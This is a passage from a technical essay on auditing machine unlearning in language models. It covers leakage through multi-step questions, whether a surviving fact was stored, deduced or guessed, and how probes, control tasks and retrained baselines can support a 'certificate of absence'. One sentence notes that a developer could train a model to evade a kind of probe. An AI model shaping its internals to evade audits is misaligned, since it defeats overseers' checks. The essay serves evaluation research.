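| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
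| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

The task-vector method subtracts the weight changes that further training on the forget set would cause. PALU makes the model's predictions less certain at the first tokens of an answer, and attention shifting reduces attention to important words in the forget set.

In this model, NPO leaked more on all six structures than on direct questions. Across all three models and six methods, multi-step questions leaked more than direct ones in 62 of 108 comparisons, less in 45 and equally in one, so leakage depends heavily on the combination of method and structure. Qian and colleagues also tested more generally whether forgotten answers return when someone changes how they query or run the model. The multi-step answers returned more often than the direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons.

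The negative values are a reason for caution. Surviving knowledge can't make accuracy rise, so a change in how the model responds to a type of question must also affect the scores. Some multi-step questions are also easier to guess. In one, the model must name the continent where Louis Joseph held citizenship. A model that has lost the fact that he was a citizen of France could still guess "Europe" from his name.

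### Stored, deduced or guessed

When an unlearned model produces a forgotten fact, its weights may still store the fact even though unlearning suppressed it in direct answers, the model may have deduced it from other knowledge, or it may have guessed. The scores in these experiments often combine these possibilities. For example, the judge in *CiPO* (2026) gives each trace one score for how much it "retains, reconstructs, or hints at" the forgotten knowledge.

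A correct guess becomes likely when an evaluator draws many samples, as in the earlier tests with 64. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt, it has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of guessing it at least once in 64 attempts. Using invented facts doesn't prevent guessing. In the family dataset by Wu and colleagues, children share their father's surname, so the names alone suggest who is related.

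Three comparisons help separate the explanations:

| Comparison | If stored | If deduced | If guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a model without the target but with its supporting facts | Answer becomes rarer | Little change | Little change |
| Retrain a model without the target and its supporting facts | Answer becomes rarer | Answer becomes rarer | Little change |
| Count equally plausible wrong answers | Rarer than the right one | Rarer than the right one | About as common as the right one |

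Retraining is feasible when researchers have added invented facts to a model, but rarely for facts from its original training data. Researchers can also rule out deduction by choosing each invented fact at random, independently of everything else in the data. More than one explanation can apply at once, for example if the model deduces that an answer must be one of two names and then guesses between them.

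Replacing the reasoning trace, as Li and colleagues did, tests whether the model needs the written steps. It does not show whether the model stored the fact or deduced it, because a model may need the steps to reach a stored fact, and a strong model may deduce a fact without them. The trace itself is only weak evidence of deduction, since it may contain two supporting facts before the answer even if the model could have retrieved the answer directly.

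### Does a deduced fact count as knowledge?

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether unlearning should extend to multi-step knowledge. By the standard of exact unlearning, a fact the model can only deduce doesn't count as a failure, because a model retrained without the sentence about Camila's child could also work out that the child is Wyatt. This seems the right standard when someone has asked a company to delete a particular record. Going further would mean deleting true facts that nobody asked to remove, such as the name of Camila's husband.

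If the aim is to keep hazardous or secret information from users, it hardly matters whether the model stored an answer or deduced it. A user who reads "Wyatt" learns the fact either way, so a deduced fact should count as knowledge the model still has. It is hard to decide which deducible facts to count, because what someone can deduce depends on the rules and effort available. Some facts also make another probable without implying it. In the dataset by Wu and colleagues, children were usually born in the same state as a parent, so the parent's birthplace is a good guess for the child's.

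Preventing the model from writing the final step isn't enough for this purpose either. If it still answers separate questions about Camila's husband and Xavier's child, the user can combine the two answers.

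## Which probes a certificate of absence would need

A certificate that covers later layers needs a family of probes large enough to contain whatever those layers compute. But a powerful probe in a large family can learn the answers from its own training examples and so appear to find knowledge that the model lacks. The table compares five ways to make a null result stronger evidence of absence.

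| Change to the audit | What a true null would prove | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use richer probes | No probe in the larger family can read the fact | More training data and computation | Everything outside the larger family |
| Add the model's remaining layers to the probe | The covered readers can't find the fact later in the same pass | Probing every later layer | Further tokens and outside processing |
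| Require statistical independence | Nothing computed from the hidden states alone reveals the fact | Samples can't establish it, and many questions rule it out | Facts stored in later weights |
| Cover every efficient reader | No feasible computation on the hidden states reveals the fact | A proof, which no trained network has | False hardness assumptions and keys in later weights |
| Compare with a model that never had the material | The probes get no more from the unlearned model than from the other one | Training a second model | Other probes, and facts both models can deduce |

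### Richer probes and parity

A linear probe can't detect whether two coins differ, but a probe that also multiplies pairs of coordinates can. That probe fails on the parity of three or more coins. Let x₁, …, x_k be fair coins coded as −1 and 1, and let their parity Y be their product, which is −1 when an odd number of coins show −1. Let V contain every probe whose logit is a polynomial p(x) of degree below k. Linear probes are the case of degree 1.

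The log loss of such a probe is ℓ(Y·p(x)), where ℓ(u) = log₂(1 + e^(−u)). This function is convex, so

E[ℓ(Y·p(x))] ≥ ℓ(E[Y·p(x)]) = ℓ(0) = 1 bit.

The average of Y·p(x) is 0 because each term of p, multiplied by Y, averages 0. A term contains fewer than k different coins, since squares of coins equal 1 and drop out. Multiplying it by Y cancels those coins and leaves the product of the others. At least one coin is left, and a product of different fair coins averages 0.

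No probe in V therefore beats the constant guess, whose loss is also 1 bit. At degree k, the information recovered by a probe with logit a·x₁x₂…x_k approaches the full bit as a grows. With 12 coins, an auditor who raised the degree one step at a time would find exactly zero information at degrees 1 through 11 and the full bit at degree 12.

A network needs little depth for the same task. Code the coins as 0 and 1 again, and let s be their sum. The expression

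s − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − … ± 2ReLU(s − k + 1)

equals 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even, so a single layer with k − 1 hidden units is enough. A deeper network can instead combine the coins in pairs, which takes three layers for 8 coins and ten for 1,024.

The number of coefficients in a polynomial probe also grows quickly with its degree. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a polynomial of degree 2 has about 8.4 million coefficients, and one of degree 3 has 11.5 billion. The auditor doesn't know in advance which degree is enough, because that depends on how the layer encodes the coins. If a layer replaces eight coins with the parity of the first four and the parity of the last four, the degree needed to compute the parity of all eight drops from 8 to 2. *Approximate degree lower bounds for oracle identification problems* (2023) studies vectors that hold the parities of random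 subsets of the coins. A polynomial of degree d in these numbers can approximate the overall parity only if there are at most d subsets that together contain every coin an odd number of times. In that case, a polynomial of degree d can also compute the parity exactly.

Neural-network probes avoid the rapid growth in the number of coefficients, and they can represent parity if their hidden layer is wide enough. But gradient descent is known to have trouble finding parities of many bits, so a failed network probe may only mean that training went wrong.

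Experiments give no obvious point at which to stop enlarging the probe. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained probes to reconstruct a layer's input from its output in image networks. They began with a linear map and then added a hidden layer 1, 4 or 16 times as wide as the layer's output. Where the network layer compressed its input, wider probes kept recovering more, so they treat each score as a lower bound on how much can be recovered. Comparisons between trained and random layers depended less on the probe's size. In 18 of 20 cases, the linear probe and the widest probe agreed on whether a trained layer preserved more of its input than a random one.

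### The remaining layers as part of the probe

In practice, adding the model's remaining layers to the probe means training probes at every later layer. The tuned lens seems to require less work. It trains an affine map for each layer to make the mapped hidden state imitate the model's final output. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, avoid it because its maps absorb computation from later layers, while they want to measure what a layer itself makes readable. An auditor would want that computation included, but an affine map can represent only affine functions, so it would still miss an exclusive-or computed by later layers.

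These probes still cover only one forward pass, and the model runs another for each token it writes. A family of probes that included any number of passes would be closed under further passes, but nobody can test all of it. An auditor can instead have the model write many answers and search them for the fact, but this covers only the prompts and answer lengths tried. Probes built from the remaining layers also don't account for users who may pass the text to another model, combine answers from separate conversations or, if they have the weights, train the model further.

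### Statistical independence

If Y is independent of the whole table of hidden states at layer 12, then by the classical data-processing inequality it is also independent of every function of that table, including anything people or programs outside the model compute from it, so the auditor doesn't have to defend a choice of probes.

Samples alone can't establish this, however. Suppose a lookup table contains the result of a separate coin toss for every possible hidden state, and Y is the entry for the state that occurs. The state then determines Y. But until a state repeats, the labels in the sample are distributed exactly like coin tosses independent of the state. Different prompts almost always give different states, so no test can tell the two cases apart without further assumptions.

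A secret can be independent of a model because of how it arose. A random password chosen after training, for example, is independent of every hidden state and every weight if it never enters the prompt. For a fact in the training data, a certificate of absence would require Y to be independent of the hidden states and the later weights taken together, since a later layer may supply the fact, as in the birthplace example.

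When the auditor fixes the model and the facts and varies only the question, a layer's hidden states usually can't be independent of the answer, because hidden states that identify the question also determine the answer. An independent layer would have to lose the information that distinguishes questions with different answers, and the model could then hardly respond to what the user asked.

### Every efficient reader

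Cryptography settles for less than independence. Let G be a pseudorandom generator, as described earlier, with a secret random seed s of k bits, and let u be a truly random string as long as G's output. In the definition that Finzi and colleagues use in their work on epiplexity, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|

must eventually fall faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in k. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with k.

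Suppose a hidden state holds a random one-million-bit message XORed with G(s), the output of a pseudorandom generator G on a 256-bit seed s. If different seeds give different strings, the state carries 999,744 bits of Shannon information about the message, but an efficient reader without the seed can extract practically none of it. Applying an efficient function t to the state doesn't help that reader, because if an efficient test D succeeded on the output of t, then D∘t would be an efficient test that succeeds on the original state.

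The definition even lets D use a fixed advice string for each input length, so D may contain the weights of a large network, as long as they don't depend on the seed. If a later layer's weights hold the seed, that layer can decrypt the message, as with the independent key in the earlier cipher.

For a single trained network, restricting readers to polynomial time rules nothing out, because a big enough lookup table can compute any function of finitely many inputs. An auditor would have to set a specific limit, T, on the number of operations a reader can use. If no reader with T operations gains more than ε bits from layer 12, then no reader with T − c operations gains more than ε bits from anything computed from layer 12 in c operations. An 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, so a million tokens take about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is negligible if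 T is 10²⁴.

No trained network comes with a proof of such a guarantee. Cryptographers design a cipher so that they can prove that anyone who broke it could also solve a problem they believe to be hard, though that belief can be wrong. Gradient descent doesn't structure hidden states to make such a proof possible.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results about hard problems depended. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a formula made of three-variable clauses. The hypothesis states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow explains that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows like n log log n / √(log n), which is slower than n. Results that assumed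 the hypothesis lose their support, although their conclusions may still be true.

The refutation doesn't by itself break cryptography. Ciphers need problems that take more than polynomial time, and the new running time is still far above any polynomial. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives no new result for problems such as Subset Sum, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

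Some of the evidence for hardness assumptions resembles a failed probe, because it consists of searches that found nothing. A later post on the same blog, Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), reproduces a two-year-old draft about two other conjectures, on how fast an algorithm can find three numbers that sum to zero or all the shortest paths in a network. The draft's first reason for believing each conjecture was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and found none, but both conjectures have since been disproved.

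### A model that never had the material

The auditor can also compare the model with one retrained without the unwanted data, which is the standard for exact unlearning. The auditor fits the same probes, with the same training examples, to each layer of both models and subtracts one model's gains from the other's. If a probe guesses some answers from the wording of the question or learns them from other examples, it should do so in both models, so the subtraction largely removes that part of its success.

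A clear difference between the probes' scores on the unlearned and retrained models is strong evidence that unlearning left something behind, though that may be a trace of the unlearning itself. A difference near zero means only that these probes get no more from the unlearned model than from the retrained one. The probes may be too weak to extract the fact from either model, or both models may be able to deduce it. Two training runs on the same data can also give different scores, so one retrained model is not enough to estimate that variation.

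The main obstacle is the amount of computation retraining requires. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes SISA methods, which divide the training data into shards and train a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only part of the system. Large language models usually aren't built this way.

Dai and colleagues show what such a comparison can miss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on some competition mathematics problems and left out others. At each layer they measured how much a linear probe beat a constant guess at the next token of a reference solution, and how much the model's own output matrix did. For each score they then calculated

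(average change for included problems) − (average change for excluded problems),

where "change" means the difference from the model before this training. The subtraction removes effects that the training has on all such problems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised both scores more for included problems, and the difference grew with repeated exposure. A reinforcement-learning method designed to reveal which problems a model had trained on behaved differently. At the final layer it produced a difference of up to 0.20 nats for the model's own output matrix, but no comparable difference for the trained probes. An auditor should therefore compare what the models' own output matrices read as well as what new probes read.

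### Control tasks

The arguments so far give the auditor reason to use more powerful probes. But Hewitt and Liang (2019) warn in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a hidden state preserves its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

Their control tasks measure how easily a probe does this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. No grammar connects a word to its random tag, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise the tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, they obtained these percentages:

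| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high score is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help, although it was then the most popular way to limit probes.

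Control accuracy doesn't depend only on the probe, though. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's selectivity rose to 31.4 while its real accuracy fell to 96.6, so its control accuracy was 65.2, six points lower than on the first layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether success on a control task comes only from the probe, because its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

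A control also has to be designed for the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from written reasoning to predict whether patching a state into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control gave every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they used more than position.

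Control tasks also help interpret a null result. If a probe learns random labels for the questions but fails on the real answers, the auditor at least knows that the probe's training worked and that the hidden states still identify the questions. If the probe fails on both, the auditor learns very little.

### Floors and ceilings

A probe's score is also hard to interpret without knowing what simpler information would predict. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a stated set of simple inputs, such as the letter sequences in a question. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. For a probe with score R²,

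share of headroom recovered = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg estimated floors for several published probes, using accuracy in place of R² where the target was a category. For Othello, the simple input recorded who placed each disc but not the later flips that change a disc's colour.

| Published probe | Floor | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Othello: black, white or empty (linear) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
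| Othello: mover's, opponent's or empty (linear) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth: trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| User's age, gender, education or status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The published probes for user attributes scored about as well as a classifier that saw only the conversation's words. The conversations were written to reveal the attributes, so the scores don't show whether the model represents those attributes. Similarly, in their membership tests, Dai and colleagues count a probe as informative only if it beats a text-only classifier and if a probe trained on shuffled labels stays at chance.

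A probe's score can fall because the ceiling has fallen, rather than because the hidden states have become less informative. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, and probed them for the total precision of the evidence. On a different kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%. If the floor and ceiling coincide, the audit can't detect anything, so a score at the floor doesn't show that the knowledge is missing.

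Even with plenty of headroom, a score at the floor doesn't show that a fact is absent. Suppose simple cues in the question explain 30% of a target's variance, and the hidden state has lost those cues but explains a different 30%. A probe on the state alone scores exactly at the floor, but a probe given both the cues and the state would reach 60%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* found such a case in its chest X-rays. After erasure, an attack on the image vectors predicted chest tubes less well than the diagnosis alone did, but within each diagnosis group the vectors still revealed who had a tube. The auditor should therefore also add the hidden state to the simple inputs and measure the gain, as conditional probing does.

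### New facts and learnable skills

Even a powerful probe can't infer randomly assigned answers it wasn't trained on. Suppose someone assigned each of 200 invented authors one of ten birthplaces at random. The auditor trains a probe on 100 authors and tests it on the other 100. If the model holds nothing that depends on the test authors' birthplaces, the probe's expected score is 10 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 3. A score of 30 would be strong evidence that the facts came from the model's weights.

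This protection disappears when the answers follow a rule. A probe with enough hidden units could learn addition from 10,000 sums and then solve new ones, because the model's hidden states encode the numbers. Its success would not show that the model itself could add. Many dangerous capabilities are more like addition than like recalling a person's birthplace, since they consist partly of methods that apply across problems.

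For skills, the auditor needs to compare how quickly the probe learns from the unlearned model and from a model that never saw the material. If the speeds are the same, the unlearned model probably gives the probe no special help. Using few training examples makes the comparison more sensitive, because the probe should need fewer of them if the skill is already readable from the layer. Equal results still don't mean that users can't get the skill, because they could train an add-on similar to the probe.

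### The case for linear probes

Given these problems, linear probes are attractive because they are easy to train and comparatively selective. There is also an architectural argument for them. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) observe that transformer components pass information on through linear maps, such as the matrices that attention applies to the states it copies and the output matrix that produces the logits. They prove that if a linear map can decode a feature in every context, the relevant part of the hidden state lies in the same subspace in every context.

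The theorem explains why linear probes succeed so often, but it can't support a null result. It assumes that a linear map can decode the feature, so it doesn't cover features for which this fails. In the coin example, the hidden unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) takes its input through a linear map, the sum x₁ + x₂, but a linear probe for exclusive-or can't use that sum until the ReLU transforms it. An MLP in a transformer also applies a linear map and then a nonlinear function. Attention begins with linear maps too, but it then multiplies their results together and applies a softmax.

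In the same paper, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. In some runs, the MLP answered about 95% of the problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20% right. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. They take this as evidence that linear output layers force hidden states into a linearly readable form. But every layer of a standard transformer except the last has further MLPs after it, so an auditor's linear probe at layer 12 of 32 could similarly miss information that later MLPs can extract.

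The case for linear probes is strongest at the last layer, because a linear map produces the logits from it. Lee and colleagues note that two prominent theoretical accounts of linear structure in language models apply only to that layer. Their survey also lists features found in other forms, such as token positions that a recurrent network stored in concentric shells. If the activations for two labels are spread evenly over circles with the same centre, their means coincide and linear probes get 0 bits of information about the label.

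In work covered by the survey, researchers found linear representations in two language models for relations between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not for relations between words that occur together less often, such as a company and its chief executive. A linear probe might therefore fail on an obscure fact before anyone has tried to remove it. Its failure after unlearning is little evidence that the fact is gone unless the same kind of probe succeeded on the original model.

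### A model wording

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representations is well defined only for a stated model, location, feature and dataset. A certificate of absence needs at least as much detail, plus the probes, the sample size and the tolerance. For a planted fact, it could read:

The auditors tested whether probes could recover the birthplaces of 20,000 invented authors from the unlearned model with its weights fixed. For each author, a separate fair coin toss had decided whether the original training data gave the birthplace as Oslo or Lima, and nothing else in the data depended on the toss. The auditors asked the model one fixed question about each author and recorded the hidden states after each of layers 12 to 32. For each layer, they trained two probes on the states at all token positions together, one linear and one with a single hidden layer of 512 units. They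 used 10,000 authors for training and the other 10,000 for testing. With 95% confidence for all 42 probes jointly, no probe gains more than 0.02 bits on average over a constant guess. Before unlearning, the same procedure gained at least 0.9 bits at one or more of these layers. The certificate does not cover other probes, other questions, generated text, further training of the model or readers with additional information.

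The certificate refers to "42 trained probes" because a claim about every probe of these kinds would need the much looser bound for whole families of probes. The sample of 10,000 is large enough for a claim about the 42. If a probe's gain has a standard deviation of 0.3 bits across authors, the margin covering all 42 probes is about 0.009 bits, so a measured gain of up to about 0.01 bits would still meet the tolerance.

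The success before unlearning shows that the procedure can find the birthplaces when the model encodes them in the original way. Unlearning may have changed the encoding, so the probes could still miss what remains. The auditors should also choose probes that the developer did not train the model against, since a method such as PARS could train a model to evade one kind of probe.

Answers about real facts may be guessable, because they weren't set by a coin toss. The auditors would then have to use a model retrained without the material as the baseline, instead of a constant guess, and state how far the probes' gains on the two models may differ. They would need a separate result to cover generated text. For example, they could sample 100 answers of up to 500 tokens for each author and compare how often the correct city and the other city appear.
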